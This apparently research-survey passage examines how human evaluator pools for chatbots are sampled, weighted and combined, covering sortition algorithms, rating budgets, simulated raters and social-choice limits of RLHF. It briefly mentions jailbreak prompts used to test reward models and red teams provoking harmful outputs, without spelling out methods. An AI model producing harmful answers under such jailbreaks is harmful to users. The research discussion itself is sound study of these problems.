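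### Choosing evaluators by something closer to the judgement

If a developer wants evaluators with varied opinions, people's past judgements are a better guide than their age or sex. The developer could ask 1,000 candidates to judge the same 20 answers and then recruit people from across the range of responses. OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT was similar, but it favoured candidates who agreed with the researchers. Someone's views on religious jokes may reveal little about how cautious they think medical advice should be, so the developer would need test questions on every subject that matters. Whoever wrote the questions would partly decide which differences counted.

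Developers could also choose evaluators by their attitudes. *Beyond Demographics* cites research on recognising sexist text in which people's attitudes to the subject mattered more than their demographics. But the more closely a question about attitudes resembles the judgement evaluators will make, the more easily a developer can predetermine the result. For example, if a company asks candidates whether religion is a fair target for comedy and then decides how many people with each view to hire, it has largely decided which religious jokes its chatbot may tell.

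Aroyo and colleagues used demographics as a stand-in for social experiences that are difficult to measure directly. This works best when the answer being judged is about the evaluator's own group. Orlikowski and colleagues cite research in which LGBTQ people found homophobic content more toxic than other evaluators did, and they think demographics might have helped more in their own experiment if the comments had been about particular groups.

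If a developer knows which experience its evaluators need, such as having lived with a controlling partner, it can ask candidates about that instead of recruiting by sex. Such questions are intrusive, though, and some people with the most relevant experience may prefer not to answer.

Developers often don't know in advance which experiences matter. Recruiting a mix of ages, sexes and ethnic groups is an easy precaution, even if it captures only a small part of how people differ. If the pool is meant to have authority, its members' demographics matter whether or not they predict judgments. A public panel with no women would deny half the public a say, even if women would have voted exactly as the men did.

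## Drawing and checking a sample of evaluators

A company that says "a representative group of 1,000 Americans" judged its chatbot could mean several things. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the history of the word "representative". People have used it for a typical case, for a small group with the same proportions as the population, and for a group that includes someone from every part of the population. Some researchers also use it for data with equal numbers from each subgroup, so a subgroup that makes up 2% of the population might supply a fifth of the data.

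These meanings can conflict. For their 1929 study *Middletown*, Helen and Robert Lynd chose Muncie, Indiana, as a city "as representative as possible" of American life, but then left its Black residents out of their results. A miniature of America, or even of Muncie, would have to include them.

Statisticians also disagreed about whether "representative" describes a sample or the method of drawing it. Anders Kiaer, who proposed sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, wanted an "approximate miniature" of the population. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman shifted attention to the method. A random draw of 1,000 people may include 470 women instead of 500, but statisticians can calculate how large such errors are likely to be. The same calculation applies to any other trait, such as religion or sense of humour, even if nobody measured it. If an organiser instead picks people to match the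 census on age and sex, the match doesn't show whether their sense of humour is typical of the population.

Whether a pool of evaluators needs to be representative also depends on their task. In 1862 an American farming magazine asked readers in each town to choose a man of good judgement to estimate the local crops, and the US Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. These reporters were useful because they knew more than their neighbours. In the 1920s, after problems with accuracy, officials began asking farmers to report only on their own farms, so it mattered whether those farms were like the rest. Similarly, evaluators who predict what members of a church will find offensive need to know the members well, while those who give only their own reactions need to be representative of them.

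### From a target population to a pool

The organiser must first name the target population, which is both a moral and a practical choice. The description of that population needs a date, because opinions about chatbots can change quickly and a pool that matched the public in 2023 may not match it in 2026.

Next, the organiser needs a sampling frame, which is a list of people or some other means of reaching them. Even governments can find this difficult. Germany's population registers are kept by municipalities, so the organisers of a national assembly must first choose cities and then decide how many letters to send to each. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) offers algorithms for making these choices, tested on data from the German assembly on nutrition. For AI evaluators, the frame is usually the membership of an online panel or the workforce of a data company.

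Nobody outside the frame can take part, however many people the organiser recruits. If a share $m$ of the population is missing, the resulting error in an average is

$$m \times (\bar{y}_{\text{in}}-\bar{y}_{\text{out}})$$

where the two averages are for people inside and outside the frame. *Collective Constitutional AI*, for example, screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. Suppose that filter excluded 42% of Americans, and that they were ten percentage points less likely to approve of some rule. The estimate of public approval would then be 4.2 points too high. Chance error in a random sample of 1,000 is usually no more than about three points, and a larger sample would reduce only the chance error.

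The organiser can then divide the frame into strata, such as age groups, and draw people at random from each. A cheaper alternative is to set a quota for each kind of person and have recruiters accept suitable people until every place is full. In George Gallup's early opinion polls, interviewers found the people to fill the quotas themselves. Chasalow and Levy cite research showing that these polls included too few African Americans, immigrants, women and people on low incomes. That may have contributed to Gallup's wrong prediction that Thomas Dewey would beat Harry Truman in 1948.

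How evaluators are recruited determines who ends up in the sample. Xu and colleagues compare collecting preference data to running a survey, and recommend recruiting through several channels to reach people whom one channel would miss. For example, an online panel could supply most of the evaluators, while letters and community groups could reach people who rarely go online.

Samples of evaluators can be very small. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety test covering several Asian countries, used 12 evaluators for India, with four each for Tamil, Hindi and Indian English. Half of each group were women. Four Tamil speakers can spot a clumsy or insulting phrase, but they are too few to show how opinion divides among tens of millions of Tamil speakers.

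A simple measure of how well a pool fits its population compares each group's share of the pool, $p_g$, with its share of the population, $q_g$:

$$D=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_g |p_g-q_g|$$

If 80% of a pool is under 45, compared with 50% of the population, $D$ is 0.3, and the developer would have to replace 300 of every 1,000 people in the pool to match the population. The same measure works for opinions and habits if the developer asks the pool a question that a large random survey has already asked the public. A pool could match the census on age and still have twice the proportion of daily chatbot users found in the population.

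### Weighting and its price

Suppose a pool of 1,000 evaluators has 800 younger people and 200 older ones, but the population is split evenly. Replacing 300 of the younger people with older ones is expensive, so organisers often weight the answers instead. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool, so each younger person counts as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 people and each older person as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

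Weighting makes the result more sensitive to the 200 older people, each of whom now has four times the influence of a younger one. The effective sample size is the number of people in an unweighted sample that would give an equally precise average:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{800\times 0.625^2+200\times 2.5^2}=640$$

The developer has paid for 1,000 people, but the results are only as precise as those from a sample of 640. The margin of error on an even split of opinion therefore rises from about 3.1 percentage points to 3.9.

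That is a reasonable trade-off if the 200 are typical of older people, but older people who join online panels may be unusually keen on technology. Suppose 70% of younger people in the country approve of humanlike chatbots but only 40% of older people do, so the national figure is 55%. If 70% of the older people in the pool approve, weighting corrects the pool's age profile but leaves its approval figure at 70%.

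A developer who tries to match several traits at once will have few people in each combination of traits. Two sexes, four age bands, five ethnic groups and three political leanings make 120 combinations, so a pool of 1,000 has an average of about eight people in each. If eight people split evenly on a question, the margin of error is about 35 percentage points. Many combinations will have fewer people. For example, an ethnic group with 2% of the population would supply 20 people to fill 24 combinations of sex, age and politics.

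Most organisers match the panel to the population on each trait separately. A panel of 40 can then have 20 women and 20 people under 45 but no women under 45. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) warns that selection methods with separate quotas may systematically leave out such groups.

A developer that wants to study small groups and also describe the whole public can recruit extra people from the small groups, then give each of them less weight in the overall result so that they don't distort it. For the HUMAINE project, Petrova and colleagues recruited similar numbers of people for each of 22 groups and adjusted the overall ranking of chatbots using American and British census data.

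### Fair lotteries

The authority of a pool of evaluators depends on people's chances of joining it as well as its final make-up. Organisers of citizens' assemblies usually invite thousands of people at random and then choose a panel from those who volunteer. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, explain that some groups, such as college graduates, tend to be over-represented among the volunteers, so organisers impose quotas. The quotas make it almost impossible to give every volunteer an equal chance. If 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates volunteer for a panel that must have ten of each, a graduate has a 12.5% chance of being chosen and a non-graduate has a 50% chance.

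When a sample must meet several quotas, the selection method can give some people a much lower chance of being chosen than necessary. An earlier algorithm, LEGACY, chose people one at a time while trying to avoid combinations that would break a quota later. Flanigan and colleagues compared it with their own algorithm, LEXIMIN, on data from ten real panels. For one panel, 312 people volunteered for 35 places, so the average chance was 11.2%. LEGACY gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.32% or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 6.7%.

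LEXIMIN first finds a collection of panels that each satisfy every quota. It then assigns each panel a probability, making the lowest chance any volunteer has of being selected as high as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on. Finally, it draws one panel at random using these probabilities.

Suppose two young women, two older men, one older woman and one young man volunteer for a panel of two, which must have one person of each sex and one from each age group. Four possible panels pair a young woman with an older man, and a fifth pairs the older woman with the young man. If the organiser picks one of the five at random, the older woman has a 20% chance of serving and each young woman has a 40% chance. LEXIMIN instead gives the fifth panel a one-in-three chance, so all six volunteers are equally likely to serve.

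But LEXIMIN can reach this result with only three panels, by always pairing the first young woman with the first older man, and the second with the second. Some people could then never serve together. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) studies this drawback using data from 86 real lotteries. Its alternative, MAXENTROPY, gives every valid panel an equal chance. This is equivalent to repeatedly drawing a whole panel from a hat until one satisfies all the quotas, though the actual algorithm is much faster.

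Panels from MAXENTROPY had more varied combinations of traits than panels from LEXIMIN. The researchers also removed one quota at a time, such as the one for age, and checked how often panels met it anyway. In many cases where a MAXENTROPY panel had some chance of meeting the removed quota, a LEXIMIN panel had none. This matters because a panel's members always differ in ways the organiser didn't think to set a quota for.

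MAXENTROPY gave volunteers less equal chances than LEXIMIN did. Across 47 lotteries, the volunteer least likely to be chosen had an average chance of 3.4% under MAXENTROPY and 8.0% under LEXIMIN. A third algorithm keeps LEXIMIN's chances but spreads them over as many panels as possible. In the example, it would give each of the four pairings of a young woman with an older man a one-in-six chance. It produced nearly as much variety as MAXENTROPY, but it's slow, and the researchers could run it on only about half the lotteries.

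Paid evaluators may also lie about who they are to get a place. In theory, LEXIMIN is very vulnerable to this, because people who claim the right scarce traits can make their own selection almost certain as the number of volunteers grows. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) discusses the Minimax rule, which keeps the highest chance of selection for any volunteer as low as possible. De Azevedo and Gölz object that such rules usually leave many volunteers with no chance of selection. They prove that MAXENTROPY resists manipulation about as well as any method can, under certain assumptions about the volunteers.

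A developer collecting evidence has less reason to care whether volunteers have equal chances of selection, because it can correct for unequal chances by weighting the responses. If it promises the public a binding say, a volunteer with a 0.03% chance of selection could reasonably complain.

### More answers or more evaluators

A developer with money for 1,000 judgements could ask five people to judge 200 answers each or 100 people to judge ten each. The better choice depends on what it wants to learn.

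Suppose it wants a chatbot's average score, and the same $K$ evaluators judge all $N$ answers. The expected squared error is

$$\frac{\sigma_A^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{NK}$$

where $\sigma_A$ measures how much answers vary in quality, $\sigma_E$ how much evaluators vary in strictness, and $\sigma_R$ everything else. More answers reduce the first term and more evaluators the second. If these three quantities are 1, 0.5 and 1 point, 1,000 judgements give the following results:

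| Design | Typical error in the average score |
|---|---|
| 5 people judge the same 200 answers | 0.24 points |
| 20 people judge the same 50 answers | 0.18 points |
| 100 people judge the same 10 answers | 0.32 points |
| 1,000 people judge one different answer each | 0.05 points |

The last design is by far the most precise, but the developer has to recruit and train 1,000 people. It also doesn't show how opinion divides on any particular answer, and even five judgements per answer wouldn't show this reliably. If 60% of the public would approve of an answer, a majority of five randomly chosen people will still reject it 32% of the time.

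This helps to explain why studies give different advice. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, for a fixed budget, rankings of AI systems were more stable when evaluators judged each document once than when they judged half as many documents twice. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found that even five to ten judgements per answer were too few for many common comparisons of two models. For a fixed budget, results were sometimes more repeatable with as many as 100 judgements on each of a few answers. Their method treats the whole range of human responses to an answer as the standard, whereas a ranking of systems needs only averages.

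Homan and colleagues treated each judgement as coming from a new person. The same four researchers later dropped this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), which takes into account that the same person usually judges many answers. They simulated two models, one slightly worse than the other, and asked how many judgements were needed to tell them apart. On a set of toxic comments that people had judged in batches of 20, several measures, including accuracy, needed 2,500 judgements instead of 500. One strict evaluator may judge 20 comments harshly, and treating these as 20 independent opinions makes a test's result look more certain than it is.

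The best number of evaluators varied greatly between datasets. For the toxic comments, one judgement per comment was enough to test accuracy against the most common label, but most measures of how opinions varied worked best with 10 to 40 judgements. For the DICES conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, every measure that worked did best with 40 or 100 per conversation. A developer could run a small pilot to estimate how much its evaluators and answers vary before spending the rest of its budget.

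### What a matched table can hide

Companies often present a pool of evaluators as representative, using a table that compares its members' ages, sexes and ethnic groups with census figures. Even an accurate table can give a poor idea of whose judgements the company collected.

People who join a website to do paid tasks, and then choose a task about chatbots, probably like AI more than their neighbours do. Language requirements also exclude some people. OpenAI's 2025 survey, for instance, was open only to people who could read English. Someone in Senegal who reads English is likely to have had an unusual education, so answers listed under "Senegal" in a table are weak evidence of what most Senegalese think.

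A table that counts people can also misrepresent the judgements a reward model learns from, because some people give far more judgements than others. If 20 people in a pool of 1,000 did 80% of the work, much as in Anthropic's early data, each of the 20 would supply 4% of the judgements and each of the others about 0.02%. Weighting each person by their share of the work, the pool's effective sample size would be about 31, equivalent to 31 people who all did the same amount. The company could fix the table by counting each person once for every judgement they gave.

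Some evaluators may get their judgements from a chatbot. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West estimated that 33% to 46% of crowdworkers on a summarising task had used a language model to do it. Choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing a summary, so the temptation may be weaker, but evaluators who must explain their choices have a similar reason to cheat. If people of every age and background paste the question into the same chatbot, the data will contain one model's opinion even though the table shows a diverse pool. Checks on agreement can make this worse by favouring these evaluators, who will agree with one another unusually often. Petrova and colleagues used an AI model to check for lazy or repetitive messages and removed fewer than 1.6% of participants, but such a check could easily miss fluent text from a chatbot.

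Even honest people may judge differently at different times. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions change evaluators' state and so distort their judgements. For example, an evaluator near the end of a long shift might start to prefer whichever answer is shorter. If everyone works the same shift, their judgements may all be biased in the same direction, and recruiting more people won't cancel the error.

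### Simulated evaluators

Some researchers replace most of the human evaluators with a language model and prompt it to answer as, say, a retired teacher in Ohio would. This costs very little and can provide answers for all 120 combinations of traits. But the model's guesses about retired teachers may be wrong, and 10,000 guesses from one model will repeat the same mistakes.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) compares ways of using a small number of real responses to improve such simulations, which can distort estimates of public opinion if left uncorrected. One method trains the model on the real responses. Another, called rectification, uses them to measure and correct the model's error. Suppose simulated people approve of a rule 70% of the time. The developer then asks 100 real people, and 55% approve, but the model had predicted 68% for the same people. Subtracting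 this 13-point gap from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 57%.

With about 100 real responses, or 1% of a full survey, rectification reduced the bias to 5% or less, both for the whole population and for groups within it. When the number of responses was fixed, using most of them for rectification rather than training worked best.

This is a promising way to make a small sample more useful, but the 100 people must be representative. If they all come from an online panel that favours AI, the correction will reproduce that preference. Even when bias is low, chance error can still be several percentage points with 100 people. The method is least useful for groups so small that the developer can't find people to check the model against, which is also where it would save the most money. If the developer has promised the public a binding say, using simulated people doesn't keep that promise.

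### Pools for audits

The largest collections of human judgements on finished models come from public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, for example, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Petrova and colleagues, whose employer sells access to an alternative pool, criticise such sites because the voters volunteer and often judge after only a brief exchange. A defender could reply that these voters bring questions they want answered, which paid participants may not. Their votes are decent evidence of what keen users like, but weak evidence of what people who would never visit the site like.

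Companies can also choose which models to show voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. If a company tests ten equally good versions and publishes only the best result, luck alone will raise that score by about 1.5 times its typical error. A more representative group of voters wouldn't prevent this.

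Red teams need a different mix of people. Their members try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, so an auditor wants people who know about many ways things go wrong. A former fraudster, a teenager who knows how classmates bully each other and a nurse may each find failures the others would miss. Matching the team to the census would leave too few places for people with such experience.

A few people can produce most of a red team's data, just as they can in a training pool. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes 38,961 attempts that Anthropic collected from roughly 300 crowdworkers, about 50 of whom made about 80% of them. Failures that those 50 people didn't think of are likely to be missing from the data.

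A red team's success rate doesn't measure how often ordinary users will encounter a failure. If its members succeed in 80 of 1,000 attempts, the failure rate in ordinary conversations may still be one in 100,000. To estimate that rate, an auditor would have to draw ordinary conversations at random and have other people judge them.

The people whose judgements trained a model are useful in an audit because they can tell whether it learned what they meant to teach it, but they shouldn't be the only auditors. Suppose they like confident answers more than the public does, and training makes the model more confident. Their average rating rises from 6 to 7, while the public's would have stayed at 6. An audit that used only their ratings would show a one-point improvement that wouldn't appear in the public's average.

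Recruiting new people from the same source solves only part of this problem. OpenAI's second group of evaluators for InstructGPT, for example, came from the same vendors as the first. Such a group can show that a model has learned the quirks of particular people, but it may share any preference that is common among the vendors' workers. An auditor could add a group recruited in another way, such as by post. If both vendor groups like the new model and the people recruited by post don't, the problem is probably where the developer recruits evaluators.

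### What outsiders would need to know

Researchers often leave out information that readers need to judge a pool of evaluators. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to examine 2,667 tasks in which people had labelled or judged text, from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers described recruitment for 90.4% of the tasks, but reported training for only 18.7% and language proficiency for 24.0%, and made the instructions available for 34.1%. Studies that used people to evaluate models generally reported less than studies that used them to build datasets.

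The model made some mistakes, although it matched the researchers' agreed answers about as well as two human readers matched each other. The researchers also note that a paper may leave out training that took place. Still, a reader can't check a procedure that nobody has described, and AI companies have disclosed even less about their pools in recent years.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues list facts that every study should report, including recruitment, training, pay, language proficiency, quality control and the number of evaluators per item. For subjective questions they add age, gender, country and politics. To check a developer's pool, outsiders would need these and several more:

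| Fact to publish | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| Target population, date and sampling frame | Who had no chance of taking part |
| Recruitment channels, pay, and numbers invited, accepted and removed | Whether recruitment or screening favoured one kind of person |
| Quotas, weights and effective sample size | How much the result depends on a few people |
| Languages used and how the developer tested proficiency | Whether evaluators understood the answers |
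| Full instructions and training materials | Whether evaluators gave their own views or applied the company's |
| Evaluators per answer, and the share of work done by the busiest | How many people really supplied the judgements |
| Rules on using chatbots, and any simulated judgements | Whether the judgements came from people |
| Overlap between the training and audit pools | Whether the audit was independent |
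| Individual judgements, with a code for each evaluator | Whether the combined result hides a divided pool |

The individual judgements would be especially useful because outsiders could use them to recalculate most of the other figures. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset at first gave only average scores, but Xu and colleagues note that a later version includes each evaluator's ratings. Pandita and colleagues needed codes that identify the same evaluator across answers, which few datasets have.

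Publishing so much detail could expose the evaluators. In a pool of 1,000 divided into 120 combinations of traits, some people will be the only ones with their combination, and an employer or relative might recognise them and read what they thought about abortion or religion. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn against collecting sensitive information when it is unnecessary or unsafe. For *Pluralis v0.1*, the Singaporean evaluators and some of the Korean ones could give their details in a voluntary, anonymous survey after the work. This protected them but left gaps in the data because only some replied. A developer could publish broad age groups and regions beside each judgement and let an independent auditor examine the full records in confidence.

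## How judgements from a mixed pool are combined

Even when a pool of evaluators matches the public on every figure a developer publishes, the resulting chatbot can reflect the judgements of only some of them. Evaluators disagree, but an ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score. The method used to combine their judgements into that score determines how much of the disagreement is preserved.

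### From 70% of the pool to every answer

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score $s$ and assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

If the scores are equal, people choose A half the time. They choose A 73% of the time if it leads by one point and 95% of the time if it leads by three. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the evaluators' actual choices most probable.

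The formula suits a single judge who sometimes wavers. Suppose instead that 70% of a pool always prefer A and 30% always prefer B. The reward model is fitted only to A's 70% win rate, so it scores A higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. The gap would be the same if every judge slightly preferred A but chose B 30% of the time. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as the preferences of a "mythical" user.

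The developer then trains the chatbot towards high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started with. If that model gave A and B equally often, the trained model's odds of giving A are $(0.7/0.3)^{1/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. A lower penalty means harder training:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | How often the chatbot gives A if 70% prefer it | How often if 45% prefer it |
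|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 12% |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 2% |

With hard training, the chatbot gives A almost every time if 70% of the pool prefer it, and almost never if 45% do. When the public is closely divided, the luck of who is selected for the pool can decide the outcome. If 51% of the population prefer A, a random pool of 1,000 people will have a majority for B about a quarter of the time.

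This calculation doesn't account for how much each person cares. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Its developer asks customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of the customers are well off and lose one point of benefit by reading about a grant they can't get, while the other 20% gain ten points. Mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 points per student on average, but customers prefer leaving it out in 80% of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns not to mention it.

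When people waver, their votes reveal something about how strongly they feel. If the well-off students hardly care, they might vote against mentioning the grant only 55% of the time. If the poorer students always vote for it, mentioning the grant wins 56% of the comparisons. But if someone already picks the same answer 99% of the time, caring ten times as much would barely change their votes.

### Three rules, three winners

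Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should learn from social choice theory, which studies how groups can turn their members' preferences into a decision. One of its lessons is that reasonable voting rules can produce different results from the same votes. In an example adapted from theirs, 23 evaluators rank three ways for a chatbot to respond to a bad first novel: being blunt, being gentle, or asking what kind of feedback the writer wants.

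| Evaluators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Blunt | Gentle | Ask |
| 4 | Blunt | Ask | Gentle |
| 9 | Gentle | Ask | Blunt |
| 4 | Ask | Blunt | Gentle |
| 2 | Ask | Gentle | Blunt |

The Borda count gives an answer two points for each first place and one for each second place. Asking wins with 25 points, against 24 for gentle and 20 for blunt. Instant runoff removes the answer with the fewest first places, which is asking, and blunt then beats gentle 12–11. A third rule, ranked pairs, compares the answers two at a time. Blunt beats gentle 12–11, gentle beats asking 13–10, and asking beats blunt 15–8, so each answer loses to one of the others. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest result, blunt's win over gentle, so gentle wins.

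Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can avoid every such difficulty. He required a rule to work for any set of rankings, produce a consistent group ranking, put A above B if everyone does, and rank A against B using only how people rank those two. With three or more options, the only rules that meet all these conditions make one person a dictator. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that the last condition has to be given up, so the order of two answers will sometimes depend on how people rank a third.

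This can happen with the Borda count, which ranks gentle above blunt when asking is also an option. If the developer removes asking from the comparisons, blunt beats gentle by one vote.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, which in their version is an answer's average chance of beating another answer. The proof assumes that evaluators compare randomly chosen pairs and that the reward model can give any answer any score. In the example, the chatbot would learn to ask the writer first. Whoever decides which answers evaluators see can therefore influence how the reward model ranks the others.

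The Borda count often does no harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it ranks answers by average benefit if people's differences follow roughly the same pattern for every answer. It can go wrong when one answer divides the pool much more than the others do, as mentioning the grant does. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which answer has the highest average benefit. But they don't think strong feelings should always get more weight, since a model that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

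Evaluators can also disagree because the developer gave them different instructions. Anthropic's 2022 data combined comparisons of how helpful answers were with comparisons of how harmful they were. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each part and another on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25% for the model trained on both.

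They then trained a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer. When they judged answers by the bottom of that range, the rate fell to 13%, and the model recognised helpful answers almost as accurately (66% against 68%). But this method nearly gives a veto to whoever likes an answer least. That is sensible for bomb-making instructions, but it would also have let the students who were bored by the Pell Grant keep it out of the answers.

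### How much benefit the method can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure a training method by its distortion, which is the highest average benefit any model could have given people divided by the average benefit they got. A distortion of 2 means people got half of what was possible. Each answer gives each person a benefit between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ describes how reliably people choose the answer that is better for them. When $\beta$ is 5, people pick the better of two answers 99% of the time if its benefit to them is 1 point higher, and 62% of the time if it is 0.1 points higher.

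If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible answers. This is about 1.1 when $\beta$ is 1, 2.5 when it is 5, and 5 when it is 10.

An example shows why. Suppose $\beta$ is 5, and 4.8% of people gain a full point from answer A and nothing from any other answer. Everyone else gains nothing from A and 0.02 points from each of the others. The minority nearly always chooses A, and the majority chooses against it only slightly more than half the time, so A wins half of its comparisons, as does every other answer. A's average benefit is 0.048 points, two and a half times the 0.019 points of any other answer, but the developer cannot discover this from single comparisons, however many it collects. If each person compared several pairs and the developer recorded who made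 each choice, it could in principle find the minority.

Ordinary RLHF has a worse guarantee than the best possible one. When $\beta$ is 5, its distortion could be as high as 6.4 even if the developer put no limit on how far the chatbot could move from the original model. With such a limit, the worst case grows exponentially with $\beta$. The reward model fits the pairs that evaluators often compared at the expense of rare ones, and the limit may leave the chatbot choosing between two answers that evaluators rarely compared.

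An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. For the first novel, that mix is gentle 64% of the time, blunt 27%, and asking, which wins the Borda count, only 9%. However, Nash learning doesn't protect an ordinary minority. If there are only two answers and 70% of a pool prefer A, it picks A every time.

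Gölz and colleagues constructed these worst cases to find the limits of each method. The cases don't show that today's chatbots deliver only a fifth of the benefit they could deliver.

### Evaluators who misreport their preferences

People can sometimes get a better result by lying about what they want. In the example of the first novel, nine evaluators rank gentle first, asking second and blunt last. If two of them pretend to prefer blunt to asking, the Borda scores become 24 for gentle, 23 for asking and 22 for blunt, and their favourite wins. If all nine do it, blunt, their last choice, wins with 29. To lie successfully, an evaluator needs a fairly good idea of how others will vote, which a crowdworker rarely has.

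Another trick requires no such knowledge. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that when evaluators waver, each can gain influence by pretending to be more certain. Someone who slightly prefers A, and would honestly choose it 60% of the time, gains influence by choosing it every time. If everyone does this, their choices no longer show how strong their preferences are.

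Contractors who will never use the chatbot have little reason to use either trick. A public panel whose decisions on political answers were binding would have more reason, especially if a campaign group told its members how to vote.

Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a rule that removes the incentive to misreport. For each question, the system picks an evaluator at random and does what that person would want. Economists call this a random dictatorship. An evaluator's report matters only if the system picks them, and in that case an honest report gets them what they prefer. The developer doesn't need a separate model of every evaluator when the system is in use, because a single model that varies its answers can usually have the same effect on average.

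Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF has, on average, the same effect as picking a random evaluator for each question, if users ask the same mix of questions that the evaluators judged. Their proof covers a chatbot that chooses between two answers with the probabilities the reward model predicts, like the one with a penalty of 1 that gave A 70% of the time. If the developer trains harder, the majority's preference decides the answer, and the results follow the Borda count, which is open to tactical voting.

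The price of the random rule is that it often follows people in the minority. On a question that divides 100 people 70 to 30, always giving A satisfies 70 of them. Following a random person satisfies 58 on average. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the loss for four sets of real choices, compared with a rule that knows everyone's preferences and maximises the average benefit:

| Choices | Average gap between majority and minority | Benefit lost |
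|---|---|---|
| Which patient should receive a kidney | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Which chatbot answer is better | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Who should receive donated food | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Whom a car should spare in a crash | 41 points | 41.8% |

The random rule lost more when people were more evenly divided. The food data came from only 19 people, while the chatbot data came from 2,387. The researchers also had to estimate how strongly people felt from how consistently they chose, so a decisive person and a passionate one would look alike.

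### What one evaluator does to another

The same paper proposes a way to measure whether including one person in a pool helps or hurts someone else. The developer trains one model with everybody's judgements and another without person $n$, then compares how well each serves person $m$:

$$\Gamma_{n,m}=U_m(\text{with } n)-U_m(\text{without } n)$$

Here $U_m$ is the benefit that person $m$ gets from the model, compared with a model that chooses answers by tossing a coin. If $\Gamma_{n,m}$ is negative, person $m$ would have been better off if $n$ had not taken part.

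This would be a useful check on a mixed pool, because it accounts for people's influence on the finished model as well as their numbers. It isn't yet reliable enough for chatbots. When Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the measure twice, each time using a different half of each person's choices, the two sets of results correlated at 0.90 for kidneys but only 0.39 for chatbot answers and 0.08 for car crashes. The kidney data included about 480 choices per person, compared with 57 for the chatbots. A developer that wants to know whom its pool is hurting would need many more judgements from each evaluator than it usually collects.

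The researchers found that some of the 2,387 people who judged chatbot answers would be worse off than with a coin toss under ordinary RLHF, under the random rule, and even under a rule that maximised the average benefit. They therefore tested a rule with a floor, which maximises the average benefit on condition that nobody falls below a set level. In effect, this rule gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor, until they reach it.

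The floor worked, but it lowered the average, and a few people accounted for almost all of the drop. Whether they deserve the protection depends on what they wanted. One might be a member of a small church who objects to insults, and another might enjoy insulting that church and resent a chatbot that refuses to help, but a floor based only on preferences protects both.

### Training for the worst-off group

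*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies a similar idea to groups. The developer fits a separate reward model to each group's judgements, then trains the chatbot to make the lowest group's score as high as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ F_u(\pi)$$

where $F_u(\pi)$ is the average score that group $u$'s reward model gives to the answers of chatbot $\pi$. (The full version also includes a penalty for moving away from the original model.) This is Rawls's rule for the worst-off, with groups in place of individuals.

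Suppose answer A is worth 1 to the larger group and 0 to the smaller one, and answer B is the reverse. Always giving A leaves the smaller group with 0, so the rule gives each answer half the time, and both groups get 0.5. If a compromise answer is worth 0.6 to both groups, the chatbot always gives that one. This is the method's best feature, because a majority vote between A and the compromise would choose A.

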